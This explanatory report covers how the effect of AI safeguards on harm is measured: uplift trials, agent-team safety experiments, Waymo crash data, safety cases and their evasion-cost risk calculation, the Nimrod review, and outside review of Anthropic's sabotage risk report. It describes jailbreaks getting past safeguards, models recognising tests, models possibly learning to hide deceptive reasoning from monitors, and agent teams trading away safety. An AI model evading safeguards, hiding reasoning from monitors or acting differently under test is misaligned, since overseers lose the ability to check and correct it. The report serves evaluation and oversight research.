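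Four people in the AI group (5.2%) and five in the internet group (6.6%) completed the core tasks. The difference is well within chance, but the 95% range for AI's effect is wide, from cutting the success rate by about three quarters to multiplying it by 2.6. The researchers had planned for success rates of 19% and 40%. Because so few people succeeded, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success.

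Other results suggest that the models helped a little. The AI group did better on 21 of the 22 steps the researchers tracked, and 69% of its members succeeded at growing cells, compared with 55% of the internet group. In an analysis designed afterwards, the researchers estimated that the AI group was about 1.4 times as likely as the internet group to succeed at a typical task, with a range from 0.74 to 2.62. Participants in both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model.

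The models' safety classifiers were off, so this trial tested the hazard, not a mitigation. Still, a safeguard cannot prevent more harm than the model would have added. If models from mid-2025 barely helped novices in a laboratory, even a perfect filter on them would have prevented little harm from similar novices. But models have become far more capable since then, and Hong and colleagues warn against treating their result as a worst-case estimate.

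To test a safeguard, a trial needs another group that uses the model with the safeguard on. Anthropic ran a trial like this in 2025 and described it in an appendix to its May report. It divided 24 people with scientific backgrounds but no biology experience into three groups of eight and asked them to write a plan for acquiring an infectious virus. The first group had only the internet, the second had a model without safeguards, and the third had a protected model and a tool that applied a jailbreak developed by an expert.

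The group with the unprotected model wrote significantly better plans than either of the other groups. The group with the jailbreak did no better than the group with only the internet, which suggests that the jailbreak got past the safeguards but made the answers much less useful. The trial therefore tests how much protection the safeguards still provide after one particular attack succeeds, but not how hard such an attack is to find.

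With only eight people per group, the trial had about a one-in-three chance of detecting a difference of 0.8 standard deviations, which researchers conventionally call large, so the jailbreak may have helped somewhat without the trial detecting it. Technical problems also interrupted the third group, and Anthropic gave its members an extra day to compensate. The interruption could have made their plans worse, and the extra day could have made them better. Anthropic cautions against assuming that the result holds for all jailbreaks, and the UK AI Security Institute has found some that reduce accuracy only slightly. Someone with a written plan would also still have to do the laboratory work to produce a virus, and success rates in the laboratory trial were low.

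### Trials with teams of AI agents

Comparison groups are much easier to arrange with AI agents, because researchers can run the same task repeatedly and change one thing at a time. In *Aligning AI Teams*, Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues (2026) used this approach to test measures a company might reasonably adopt when several agents work together.

In the first task, agents built a program to decide which hospital patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The instructions asked them to catch at least 95% of cases and to keep the average cost below $1,000 per patient. Meeting both targets was impossible with the data provided, so the agents had to choose between safety and cost. The researchers compared a single agent with a team of one manager and eight programmers, all running on the same Claude model. They ran most combinations about 30 times.

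Teams generally chose less safety than single agents did. With Claude Mythos Preview, the share of sepsis cases caught was 59 percentage points lower for the team than for the single agent, while with Claude Sonnet 4.6 the difference was about one point. In a second task, recommending news articles without spreading misinformation, Mythos Preview had the smallest gap of the five models, at three points. A developer therefore could not have predicted how a model would behave in a team from tests of the model alone or from its behaviour in a different team task.

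Asking agents to review each other's work did not reliably close the gap, even when the reviewers were told to consider the safety of the whole system. Appointing one agent as safety lead, with authority to change any part of the program, worked better. The most reliable measure combined a safety lead with a written safety specification from the manager. The table shows the estimated gain over an ordinary team on the sepsis task, averaged across the models, and how much of that gain the researchers could attribute to agents testing the whole program, noticing harm and trying to fix it.

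| Arrangement | Gain in sepsis cases caught | Share of the gain explained |
|---|---|---|
| Group chat | 13 points (could be chance) | 74% |
| Safety document | 15 points | 6% |
| Safety lead | 26 points | 76% |
| Safety lead and document | 32 points | 62% |
| One agent working alone | 24 points | 84% |

Srinivasan and colleagues conclude that the main problem on this task was diffusion of responsibility, in which each agent kept to its own part and left the safety of the whole to others. The document seems instead to have made agents more cautious in general. This explanation is less certain than the gains, because the researchers controlled which arrangement each team had but not which teams tested their program, and the teams that did may have differed in other ways. On the news task, the same behaviours explained the gap much less well.

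These experiments test mitigations directly. Mutual review mostly failed, even though a company could truthfully list it among its controls. But the experiments used only Claude models and involved no real patients. Higher safety scores also came with higher costs, so a hospital might not want the team that scored best. The combined measure did not always restore the single agent's level of safety, and with Claude Opus 4.6 on the news task it left a gap of eight points.

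### Waymo's crash record

Driverless taxis are one of the few AI systems whose effect on real harm outsiders can measure. Waymo, which runs them in several American cities, had driven 271 million miles without a human driver by the end of June 2026. That is close to the 275 million miles in RAND's calculation for deaths, and less severe crashes allow a comparison much sooner. Waymo reports 841 fewer crashes causing injury than human drivers would have had, a reduction of 82%, which implies about 185 such crashes instead of about 1,026.

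Waymo has an interest in the result, so an independent study is valuable. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, an American research body funded by insurers, compared Waymo's cars with human drivers in the same areas and years. Its *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) reports 68% fewer crashes per mile.

The main difficulty was deciding which crashes to count. Companies with driverless cars have to report almost every crash, even minor ones, whereas people leave about half of their property-damage crashes and a third of their injury crashes unreported, according to CBT News. The researchers therefore read the descriptions of 736 crashes involving automated cars and kept the 22% that a reasonable person would have reported to the police. For Waymo, this left 64 driverless crashes in about 50 million miles, compared against about 222 billion miles of human driving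 (Carrier Management, 2026).

Waymo's rate is about 1.3 crashes per million miles, and the implied human rate is about four. The result depends partly on the researchers' judgment, but if they had counted twice as many of Waymo's crashes, its rate would still have been about 36% lower than the human rate. Waymo's advantage ranged from 76% in Phoenix to 35% in San Francisco, though Streetsblog USA (2026) notes that inconsistent reporting may explain some of the difference. The comparison covers only the places where Waymo operates, and Quartz (2026) reports that Waymo's cars stay on urban roads the company has already mapped.

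This evidence is possible because crashes are fairly frequent, other people see them, and mileage is known for both Waymo's cars and the human drivers they are compared with on the same streets. A developer trying to measure fraud committed with its chatbot has none of these advantages. Victims may not know that AI was involved, and nobody records how many people attempted fraud without it. Even Waymo's data measure the whole system and do not show how much any single safeguard contributes. The data are also available only after the cars have been driving, so Waymo calls them a retrospective check and uses other methods to decide whether its cars are ready for the road.

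### Harms too rare to count

None of these designs can measure a safeguard's effect on a catastrophe such as a biological attack that kills thousands of people. Suppose that without safeguards, AI would contribute to one such attack every 50 years on average, and that safeguards halve the rate. The chance of a decade without an attack would be about 82% without the safeguards and 90% with them, so ten years without an attack would provide almost no evidence about whether the safeguards worked. It would take 150 years without an attack to be 95% confident that the rate was below one in 50 years, and the AI systems in question would be out of use long before then.

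Researchers cannot get a bigger sample, because there is only one world and they cannot divide it into groups with and without the safeguard. They also could not ethically run a trial in which people tried to cause real harm. Developers can therefore only give a judgment of the risk in words. In February 2026 Anthropic rated the risk that its models would help individuals or small groups to make known kinds of chemical or biological weapons as "very low but not negligible". Outsiders cannot check that rating against a record of outcomes in the way that IIHS checked Waymo's claims.

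Bengio and colleagues call the resulting difficulty for governments an "evidence dilemma". Governments that act early may entrench measures that don't work, but if they wait for conclusive data, the harm may come first.

A developer can count events that would probably come before a catastrophe, such as days on which a universal jailbreak was publicly available, or novices who get further in a laboratory with a model's help. Fewer of these events should mean less risk, but nobody knows how much less. Waymo has records of both minor and serious crashes, so it can check whether they decline together. A developer guarding against biological attacks has records of only the early events, so it has to argue that they are connected to attacks.

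## Combining the evidence into an argument that risk is low enough

A developer that cannot measure risk by counting catastrophes has to infer the risk of harm from test results, bounty records and warning signs. A safety case sets out that reasoning in writing so other people can check each step. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) traces the method to Britain's nuclear industry, which formally introduced it in 1965. It has since spread to cars, healthcare and high-rise buildings.

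A safety case covers one system, whereas a developer's safety framework is a policy for all its systems. Buhl, Sett and colleagues (2024), in *Safety cases for frontier AI*, suggest that a developer could use a safety case to explain how it has followed its framework, including the more subjective parts.

### Claims, evidence and assumptions

Suppose the cleaning shop's owners want to show that their chatbot is safe enough. They might start with the top claim that, over the next six months, the chatbot will not noticeably raise the chance that an untrained customer makes a poisonous gas. They then break this into sub-claims, for example that the filter stops an untrained customer who spends an evening trying to get past it, and that the owners would discover a broken filter within a day. Under each sub-claim they list their evidence, such as the test in which the filter stopped 190 of 200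 dangerous requests.

The owners also have to explain why the evidence supports the claim. Stopping 190 separate requests is weak evidence that the mitigation would stop a customer who keeps rewording one question all evening, unless the testers were at least that persistent. Feakins and colleagues criticise one published example for AI because it attaches evidence directly to a claim without explaining the link.

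Finally, the owners list their assumptions, the statements they rely on but have not tested. For example, they might assume their supplier will tell them before changing the underlying model. If they write this down, a critic can ask whether the supplier has promised to do so.

In the simplest safety case for an AI model, the developer argues that the model can't cause the harm even without safeguards. Shah, Irpan and colleagues at Google DeepMind call this an inability case in *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025). Once a model has the dangerous ability, the developer has to argue that its safeguards are good enough, and red-team results become the main evidence. Shah and colleagues write that red-teaming can measure how hard it is to get at the ability, but that relating this difficulty to overall risk needs more research.

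### A worked example for misuse

*An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum et al., 2025) proposes a way to make that connection. It describes a hypothetical developer whose model could help a novice cause large-scale harm. It defines a novice as someone with little or no relevant experience and less than $30,000, and counts only attempts that take more than two weeks. The developer uses refusal training, input and output classifiers, identity checks, account bans and a bounty, and it retrains its models every day to block newly discovered jailbreaks.

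The top claim is that the protected model does not raise expected harm above a threshold, L. Clymer and colleagues call this threshold T, but they also use T for the time a person spends on an attempt. The table gives the supporting claims in plain words.

| Claim | Support offered |
|---|---|
| The only serious danger is that the model helps novices along one route to harm | Experts' reading of tests of the model's abilities |
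| The test requests resemble those a novice would make | Experts' judgement |
| The tested safeguards are no stronger in practice than the ones in use | They differ only in how often repairs happen, which experts think makes no difference to novices |
| Red-teamers are more skilled than novices, well equipped and well paid | How the developer recruits and pays them |
| The model behaves the same way in tests as in use | Reasons to think it has neither the motive nor the ability to pretend |
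| The estimate of time lost to account bans is cautious | A separate test of the identity checks, adjusted by experts |
| The risk calculation errs on the side of caution, even if the safeguards suddenly collapse | Experts' judgement |
| The estimated risk for the coming month is below L | The calculation itself |
| The developer will correct a problem within a month of identifying it | Written policies |
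| The safeguards will stay in place | Written policies, and the lack of outsiders able to remove them |

The argument works only if all ten claims are true. If each had an independent 95% chance of being true, the chance that all ten were true would be about 60%. If any claim were false, the argument would no longer show that the model was safe, though the model might still be safe. The developer can partly compensate by making very cautious assumptions elsewhere, such as that novices are as good at jailbreaking as its best red-teamer.

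About half of the claims rest at least partly on experts' judgement, so even a perfect red-team exercise would leave much of the argument untested. Two of the other claims look weaker now than they did in May 2025. Clymer and colleagues supported the last one partly by arguing that no outsider was likely to remove the safeguards. But an internal setting switched off Anthropic's classifiers on its contractor platforms for eleven months. A real developer would need more than a written policy to show that its safeguards were running on every platform.

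The claim that the model behaves the same way in tests as in use relied on the judgements that models could not fake good behaviour reliably enough to pass safety testing, and that there was little reason to think a model would secretly want to help novices make weapons. The second judgement still holds, but newer models recognise tests much more often, so a developer making the same argument today would have to check the first again.

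### The curve of time spent evading safeguards

To find out how much the safeguards slow people down, experts write a set of harmful requests that represent the route to harm, and red-teamers try to get them answered. A grader scores each answer from 0, for no help, to 1, for as much help as the unprotected model would give. The developer plots how many requests each red-teamer has completed against the hours that person has spent. Clymer and colleagues call the result a safeguard evasion cost curve.

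The shape of the curve provides information that an attack success rate doesn't. One red-teamer might complete no requests for 30 hours, find a universal jailbreak, and complete ten requests in the next five hours. Another might complete one request every three and a half hours. Both finish ten requests in 35 hours, but the first could complete the next ten far sooner.

Account bans would make this test slow and erratic, so the developer measures their effect separately. In the main test, the developer tells red-teamers when it would have banned them, but lets them continue and adds time to their score for each ban. A second team measures how long it takes to get past the identity checks and open a new account. If that takes ten hours, and the first red-teamer would have been banned four times, the ten requests count as taking 75 hours instead of 35.

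The developer then combines the curves and extends them beyond the number of requests that the red team completed. This is one of the weaker steps, because a novice may need 40 answers, and the developer can't tell from ten successes in a test whether the eleventh would take five minutes or require a new jailbreak. Clymer and colleagues recommend testing continuously, possibly through a bounty, so that the developer doesn't have to extend the curves as far.

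### From evasion time to risk

The next step is to calculate how much harm the protected model adds. The calculation compares three situations: the developer has not released the model (A_none), has released it without safeguards (A_pre), or has released it with safeguards (A_post).

| Symbol | Meaning | Where the value comes from |
|---|---|---|
| a | Expected number of attempts a year | Experts |
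| D | Expected damage from one successful attempt | Experts |
| t | A given number of days spent on an attempt | – |
| T | The time a person is willing to spend on an attempt, which varies from person to person | Experts |
| f_T(t) | The probability density of T, or how common it is to spend about t days | Experts |
| p_none(t) | Chance that an attempt lasting t days succeeds without the model | Experts |
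| p_pre(t) | The same chance with the unprotected model | Experts, using tests of the model's abilities |
| p_post(t) | The same chance with the protected model | Calculated |
| r | Number of harmful requests a person has completed | – |
| Q | Requests a novice completes per day with the unprotected model | Experts, using tests of the model's abilities |
| E(r) | Total time spent evading safeguards to complete r requests, which varies from person to person | Red team |
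| f_E,r | The probability density of E(r) | Red team |
| R | Expected damage a year in one of the three situations | Calculated |
| U | Uplift, the expected damage a year that the model adds | Calculated |

The risk without the model and the risk with the protected model are:

R(A_none) = a × D × ∫ p_none(t) f_T(t) dt

R(A_post) = a × D × ∫ p_post(t) f_T(t) dt

Each integral runs from zero to infinity and gives the average chance of success across everyone who tries, with more weight on the lengths of time that people commonly spend. The uplift is the difference:

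U(A_post) = R(A_post) − R(A_none)

The paper's first formula has p_pre in place of p_none, which must be a mistake. As printed, the formula subtracts the risk of the unprotected model. The uplift would then be negative for any safeguard that reduced risk at all, and even a nearly useless filter would seem to make the world safer than having no model.

The last equation brings in the red team's results:

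p_post(r/Q + E(r)) = p_pre(r/Q)

Suppose a novice needs 40 answers and completes two requests a day with the unprotected model, so the task takes 20 days. If evading the safeguards for those 40 requests adds 30 days, the novice has the same chance of success on day 50 with the protected model as on day 20 with the unprotected one, or p_post(50) = p_pre(20). The safeguards reduce the risk because many people will give up before day 50.

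Suppose for simplicity that anyone who completes all 40 requests has a 10% chance of success, and anyone who stops earlier has none. If 40% of people are willing to spend 20 days, the average chance with the unprotected model is 4%. If only 15% are willing to spend 50 days, the average chance with the protected model is 1.5%. Without any model, the same work might take 80 days, which 10% of people are willing to spend, so the average chance is 1%.

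With ten attempts a year, the unprotected model adds 10 × (4% − 1%) = 0.3 successes a year, or about one every three years. The protected model adds 10 × (1.5% − 1%) = 0.05, or one every 20 years. If each success causes $1 billion of damage, the safeguards cut the model's added damage from $300 million a year to $50 million.

The result is sensitive to how patient people are. If 20% of people, rather than 15%, are willing to spend 50 days, the average chance with the protected model rises to 2% and the added successes double to 0.1 a year. At 25%, they triple to 0.15. A developer with a threshold of 0.08 could release the model if the share is 15%, but not if it is 20% or 25%, although the safeguards and the red team's results are identical in all three cases. Nobody has surveyed would-be attackers about their patience, so the percentage must come from experts' guesses.

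The developer also needs to know how evasion times vary, because an average can hide the fastest people. If half of novices could evade the safeguards in ten days and the other half in 50, the average would still be 30. Half of the novices willing to spend 40 days in total would then finish on day 30, even though the average suggests they would need 50 days in total.

The calculation relies on six assumptions, and Clymer and colleagues acknowledge that some of them are false. They argue that a developer can make up for this by choosing cautious inputs. That is harder for some assumptions than for others, such as the assumption that the number of attempts a year stays the same whether or not the developer releases the model. If the model's help encouraged five more people to try, there would be 15 attempts a year with the model and ten without it. The added successes would be 15 × 1.5% − 10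 × 1% = 0.125 a year, two and a half times the original estimate.

In the calculation, novices also keep using the model no matter how long evasion takes. If evasion took 70 days, they would finish on day 90, whereas without the model they would finish on day 80, so the calculated uplift could be negative. Real people would presumably stop using the model, so a cautious developer should treat any negative result as zero.

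Clymer and colleagues call this a toy model with highly uncertain inputs, but they think it is generally more useful than having no model. They also warn that a developer who makes every input as pessimistic as possible will raise false alarms and burden its business for no benefit. The calculation may be most convincing as a way to find out which guesses matter most. In the example above, better evidence about persistence would help more than another thousand hours of red-teaming.

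### How quickly the developer has to respond

Because new jailbreaks will appear after release, Clymer and colleagues add three policies. The developer releases the model only if the estimated risk is below the threshold, keeps testing the safeguards while people use the model, and corrects any problem within a month, restricting access if necessary.

The one-month deadline for correcting the problem was chosen arbitrarily, then checked with a simulation in which novices begin attempts at random times and a universal jailbreak at some point makes the safeguards useless. With the example inputs, the risk took three months to rise past the threshold, so a developer that corrected the problem within one month would have acted in time.

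The risk rises slowly after a jailbreak appears because the task takes a long time. Suppose a novice has spent 25 days on the protected model and made as much progress as an unprotected user makes in ten. Once the jailbreak appears, the novice works at the unprotected user's speed but still needs ten more days to reach the point that an unprotected user reaches on day 20. Most of the people who will benefit from the jailbreak have not started the task when it appears.

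The three months start when the jailbreak appears, but the developer's one month starts when it identifies the problem. If a jailbreak circulated privately for ten weeks before the developer heard of it, a month's work would finish in about week 14, after the risk had passed the threshold. The simulation also keeps the number of attempts constant, but a widely publicised jailbreak might attract more people. Some repairs take longer than a month, and a developer following this policy would then have to restrict access while it worked. In 2025, Anthropic expected flaws requiring new kinds of defence to take weeks to months to fix.

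A one-month response is far too slow when someone can cause serious harm within days or with only a few requests. If an attack took three days to prepare, one person with a working jailbreak could carry out ten in a month. Grok's users needed only seconds to make an abusive image, and correcting the fault later didn't help the people in images that others had already copied. Cyberattacks may increasingly be this kind of risk too, because an attacker whose agent carries out the whole attack has little to learn first.

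Anthropic considered that a novice might get a good weapons plan from a brief conversation with the model and then spend months carrying it out without the model's help. A jailbreak fix in week two would come too late to withhold the plan. Anthropic thought that people were far more likely to benefit from continued advice and provisionally left short interactions out of its main analysis, though it acknowledged that it was not confident about how likely they were. Clymer and colleagues leave fast harms as an open problem. For such harms, a developer would probably have to show that its safeguards almost always work the first time, or that it gives dangerous abilities only to people it has vetted.

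### How much proof is enough

The calculation produces a number to compare with L, but someone still has to choose L and decide how confident the developer must be that the risk is below it. Anthropic didn't put a number on either in its 2025 report, because it considered confident numerical statements about the risk infeasible. Its standard of "significant obstacles" in the most likely paths to harm was largely qualitative, and its policy called for safeguards proportional to the risk.

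The best argument for this approach is that a precise-looking number can be worse than an honest description. In the example above, a modest change in one guess doubled the result, so a developer that wanted to release its model could easily choose guesses that allowed it. Anthropic's target was also more concrete than its wording suggests. When Anthropic made the commitment, almost anyone could find and use a universal jailbreak for AI models, and it promised to make that no longer true. Outsiders can check whether it has done so without estimating the chance of a catastrophe.

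One regulator's experience suggests that requiring numerical risk estimates can also weaken oversight. In *NYTimes: The Next Accident Awaits*, a message to a mailing list for safety engineers, Leveson (2014) recalls a conversation with a European regulator whose industry had become too complex for its regulators to understand in detail. They therefore accepted companies' calculations that the probability of failure was low enough. Leveson asked how they could know whether the calculations were reasonable without understanding the designs, and the regulator had no answer.

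People who want numerical thresholds often point to industries such as aviation, where engineers design critical systems to a target of about one catastrophic failure in a billion flight hours. Their best argument is about competition. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (Anterola, Ball and colleagues, 2026) argues that AI companies' thresholds differ so much, and are often so hard to audit, that a company can weaken its precautions while claiming to meet much the same commitments as its rivals, who then come under pressure to follow. A common number would make the weakening visible. If a company has to write down the inputs to its risk estimate, critics also have something specific to dispute, which a phrase like "significant obstacles" doesn't give them.

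Much like Clymer and colleagues, they multiply the number of attacks a year by the chance that each succeeds and the harm from each success, but they also allow for AI increasing the number of attacks. Their main example is cybercrime, which by one estimate costs the world about $500 billion a year. They calculate that the developer of a model as capable as Claude Mythos Preview would have to cut attackers' effective access to about 1.5% of its unrestricted level to keep the added harm below $1 billion a year. This implies that unrestricted access would add about $67 billion in harm a year.

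The 1.5% is very uncertain. The estimate of cybercrime's cost ranges from $100 billion to $1 trillion, and the permitted access would be about 7.5% at the lowest cost and 0.75% at the highest. Anterola and colleagues also chose many of the other inputs themselves. But even with the lowest cost, unrestricted access would add about $13 billion in harm, well above their limit. A rough estimate can therefore settle a decision only when it is far from the threshold.

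When Anterola and colleagues applied the same method to biological weapons, they concluded that there was too little evidence to support a numerical estimate. Anthropic's report addressed this same risk, so the two sides agree more about it than their general positions suggest. Even for cyberattacks, the threshold that Anterola and colleagues propose doesn't depend on the dollar figures. They would require stronger safeguards once a model completed a simulated 32-step attack on a company's network in a fixed number of trials. No earlier model had completed the attack, but GPT-5.5 did so in two of ten trials and Mythos Preview in six. This threshold is easy to check, but it only determines when a model needs better safeguards, not whether those safeguards are good enough.

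British safety regulation often uses a different standard, which requires the owner of a system to make the risk "as low as reasonably practicable", or ALARP. Feakins and colleagues explain that the owner may stop adding precautions only when the cost would be grossly disproportionate to the improvement. Suppose a protected model adds $50 million of expected damage a year, and a further safeguard would cut this to $20 million at a cost of $40 million a year. A developer with a fixed threshold of $100 million could skip the safeguard. A developer that weighed costs against benefits could also skip it, because it would spend $40 million to prevent $30 million of damage. Under ALARP, the developer would probably have to add it, because the cost is only a third greater than the benefit.

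ALARP is therefore stricter than Anthropic's standard, which rejected measures with "disproportionate costs relative to their benefits" even if the disproportion wasn't gross. The developer still has to estimate how much harm each additional safeguard would prevent, but ALARP keeps the burden of proof on the developer even after the risk has fallen below a threshold. It also gives some guidance for the very worst harms. Feakins and colleagues point out that if a catastrophe counts as infinitely bad, even a negligible chance of it is an infinite risk, so no finite threshold could ever permit a release.

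A strict burden of proof works only if somebody enforces it. Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, argues in *AI companies are unlikely to make high-assurance safety cases* that if extremely capable AI arrived within about four years, companies probably could not prove to a very high standard that it was safe. One obstacle is that it is difficult to protect a model from the most capable governments. If Greenblatt is right, a government that demanded such proof would in effect be ordering companies to stop. That may be justified if the danger is great enough, but a government unwilling to stop them would do better to set a standard it will enforce.

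### The Nimrod safety case

Whatever the standard, people who set out to argue that a system is safe may stop looking for reasons to think it isn't. This is an example of confirmation bias, the tendency to notice and favour evidence for what one already believes. The best-known case in this field is the safety case for the Nimrod, a British military reconnaissance aircraft.

On September 2, 2006, a Nimrod aircraft caught fire in mid-air over Afghanistan and exploded, killing all 14 people on board. Leaking fuel had reached a very hot pipe in a part of the aircraft that had no automatic fire suppression. Charles Haddon-Cave led the official inquiry and published its findings in *The Nimrod Review* (2009). The aircraft had a completed safety case that had taken nearly four years to produce and cost more than £400,000, according to a passage quoted in the London Review of Books' *Normalisation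 of Deviance*.

Aerossurance's *Loss of RAF Nimrod MR2 XV230 and the Haddon-Cave Review* explains that those preparing the Nimrod's safety case assumed from the start that the aircraft was "safe anyway" because it had flown successfully for 30 years, and the work became an exercise in filling in forms. Those 30 years were real evidence, but weak evidence about the risk of a rare fire, particularly as the fleet was ageing and the air force had begun to fly it much more heavily.

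*Zen and the Art of Safety Case Maintenance in the Post-Nimrod World* (Haddon-Cave, 2017) describes how little anyone challenged the Nimrod safety case. The Ministry of Defence outsourced it to the aircraft's manufacturers. The people who flew and maintained the Nimrods did not help to write it, and very few of them knew it existed. Officials signed it off during a slide presentation, although it did not properly deal with 40% of the risks, including the one that destroyed a Nimrod. Haddon-Cave calls the result "paper safety", meaning documents that reassure people without making anything safer.

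An AI company could easily repeat some of these mistakes. Its staff may believe a new model is safe because earlier ones caused no disaster, and a launch date gives them a reason to finish the safety case on time. A long diagram of claims and evidence can also make an argument look stronger than its weakest step. Greenblatt argues in *Focus transparency on risk reports, not safety cases* that an emphasis on safety cases would make employees less likely to look for evidence of risk. Greenblatt would prefer companies to publish a risk report that collects evidence of both danger and safety, and that includes and criticises any safety case.

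### Writing down the case against

Haddon-Cave has called safety cases invaluable when people use them properly, and he did not recommend abandoning them. The inquiry found that skilled and careful work on the Nimrod safety case would have identified the fire risk and prevented the loss of the aircraft. It recommended making the documents shorter, writing them in-house with the people who operate the equipment, and renaming them "Risk Cases" as a reminder that their purpose was to manage danger, not to assume safety.

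One practical remedy is to record the strongest objection under each claim, along with the answer or an admission that there isn't one. In the example by Clymer and colleagues, an objection to the claim that the safeguards will stay in place might be that staff could switch them off by accident. The developer could answer that it sends test prompts to every platform each day. If it had no such checks, readers would easily see that the objection was unanswered. The same practice would have shown 40% of the Nimrod's risks as unanswered objections on the first page.

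The people who wrote the argument are poorly placed to find its faults, so someone else should look for them too. Haddon-Cave cites the safety researcher Tim Kelly's warning that a safety case needs both someone who can build the argument and someone who can attack its assumptions, and that the second is often missing. In Google DeepMind's approach, Shah and colleagues call for a red team separate from the people who built the safeguards, to reduce shared blind spots. They would also give this team advantages that a real attacker might lack, such as full knowledge of the safeguards, because an attacker may put in far more effort.

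Safety engineers disagree about whether the argument that a system is unsafe needs its own document. An influential 2024 paper on AI safety cases suggested reviewing each one alongside a "risk case", which argues that the system is too dangerous. Feakins and colleagues object that Britain's Ministry of Defence and other authorities have considered and rejected risk cases, and that the inventors of risk cases meant them to replace safety cases, not accompany them. That history is a reason for caution, but it doesn't show that a written opposing argument would fail for AI. A developer's staff have stronger reasons to favour release than to oppose it, and someone assigned to argue against it could partly correct for this.

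Feakins and colleagues think the deeper problem is that AI developers mostly write safety cases when they are about to release a finished model, so the argument comes down to saying that they tested it and found nothing too bad. An aircraft engine is safe mainly because of decisions its engineers made throughout its design, and the tests only confirm them. If AI developers started the safety case before training, they could still respond to an objection by changing the training data or the model's design, whereas in the week of release it is easiest to reword the document.

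None of these remedies has much evidence behind it. Leveson argues that reviewers suffer from the same confirmation bias as authors, and observed in 2014 that there had been few objective studies of whether safety cases improve safety. Civil aviation, which has one of the best accident records, relies instead on detailed rules that every manufacturer must follow. AI developers can't simply copy that approach, because aviation's rules came from decades of accidents and investigations. But researchers could test the remedies by planting known errors in several safety cases, giving some reviewers the list of recorded objections and others only the argument, and counting how many errors each group found.

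## Who checks the claim and what the law requires

Even a reviewer who spots every gap in a safety case has to trust its test results, which usually come from the developer. Customers, insurers and governments are in the same position. They can discount the developer's evidence or have someone independent check it.

### Why outsiders discount a developer's evidence

Suppose the cleaning shop's filter misses 10% of dangerous requests. The owners test it on five different sets of 100 such requests and publish only the result with the fewest misses. That result would average between six and seven misses instead of ten, even though the owners ran every test honestly. Customers who see only the published result can't tell that the owners ran four other tests.

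A developer likewise decides which tests to run and which results to publish. It also writes the standard it has to meet, and can rewrite it. Anthropic issued eight versions of its safety framework between September 2023 and May 2026. Many of the changes look sensible, such as clarifying wording that readers found ambiguous. But anyone checking whether Anthropic kept a promise first has to work out which version was in force at the time.

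Discounted evidence still has some value. A result that flatters the company needs a larger discount than one that embarrasses it, especially if nobody outside the company would have heard about an unflattering result. Anthropic's disclosure that its biological classifiers had been off on its contractors' platforms for eleven months was embarrassing, so it needs little discount.

### The case for keeping some evidence private

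Developers can reply that they know their own systems best, which is largely true. Their staff have watched the training, seen earlier versions go wrong and read the logs. An outside tester with a month of access probably can't learn as much.

AI companies also have reasons not to publish everything they know. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) gives two: some safety information could help malicious actors, and some is commercially sensitive, such as details of computing power and training. The first reason is strong for a list of requests that a filter misses, because an attacker could use the list immediately. Withholding commercially sensitive information mainly protects the company, though the public may also benefit if secrecy keeps rivals from building dangerous models sooner.

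Neither reason does much to justify omitting the number of tests a company ran, or the starting rate behind a reported improvement, as OpenAI did with its figures on long conversations. An attacker would gain little from either number, and readers need both to interpret the claim.

### A reviewer who sees the whole report

One compromise is to show a reviewer everything and give the public an edited version. Anthropic tried this in 2025, as practice for obligations it might take on later. *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025) concluded that there was a very low but not negligible risk that the company's models would act on their own in ways that contribute substantially to a later catastrophe. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced AI models, then checked the argument.

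METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) describes the process. METR received the unedited report, a draft of an internal review by another Anthropic team, and samples of data from earlier tests. It also gave Anthropic a checklist of assumptions that METR's judgement would depend on. One was that Anthropic had not penalised the model during training for writing down reasoning about deception. A model penalised for this might learn to leave such reasoning out, and monitors that read its reasoning would then miss it.

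Anthropic first answered this question by saying that its training had put a negligible amount of pressure on the model's written reasoning. METR's request for details prompted Anthropic to check information it already had. Anthropic found that its answer was mistaken because the amount might not have been negligible, and it revised parts of its report.

METR also found the cuts to the public version small, clearly marked and reasonable. Only two affected its conclusions: an estimate of how much more computing had gone into Claude Opus 4 than earlier models, and some details of how Opus 4 differed from Opus 4.1. Because METR confirmed that every cut was marked, readers could be fairly confident that Anthropic had not quietly removed anything else.

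METR could not verify a good deal of what Anthropic told it. It hoped to compare Anthropic's checklist answers with those of employees who hadn't seen them, but interviewed only one, whose account showed no substantial inconsistencies. It could not directly check the computing estimates. METR had its own collection of transcripts from misbehaving models and considered testing Anthropic's monitors on it, but dropped the idea after talking to Anthropic's researchers, because the behaviours did not closely match those the monitors were meant to detect. METR therefore based its view of the monitors on evidence that Anthropic supplied.

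METR agreed that the risk was low. But it had assumed good faith for many of Anthropic's answers, and it acknowledged that its methods would not work against a developer that tried to game the review. The review is therefore good evidence that Anthropic's conclusion followed from the facts as Anthropic described them, but weaker evidence that the description was accurate.

METR recommended that Anthropic test its monitors on models deliberately trained to misbehave, or on incidents that people had already identified. It also wanted Anthropic to put more effort into finding and recording incidents. A company can truthfully report that it found no worrying incidents even if it barely looked for them.

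### Reviewers who need the company's goodwill

Under a confidentiality agreement, Anthropic had the right to review METR's text before publication, but it made no changes. METR negotiated more freedom for its next large project, an assessment of whether AI agents inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI could start running without anyone's knowledge or permission. The four companies gave METR access to their most capable internal models, including the models' raw reasoning, and had no right to approve the final report.

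METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) is unusually frank about the pressures that remained. Any company could have withdrawn partway through without the public finding out. METR depends on good working relationships with developers, and this influenced how hard it pushed back on redactions. It sometimes left out unflattering claims that were neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant to its main assessment. METR stands by its conclusions, and it probably could not have got this access without making concessions. Such a report is still likely to be somewhat more favorable to the companies than the evidence alone would justify.

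Anthropic has since given reviewers more access and a more formal role. In February 2026 it rewrote its framework to require published Risk Reports covering all its deployed models. In April it gave its Long-Term Benefit Trust, which has no financial stake in the company, the power to request outside reviews of these reports and to approve the reviewers. This is an improvement because the managers whose work is under review no longer decide alone who reviews it.

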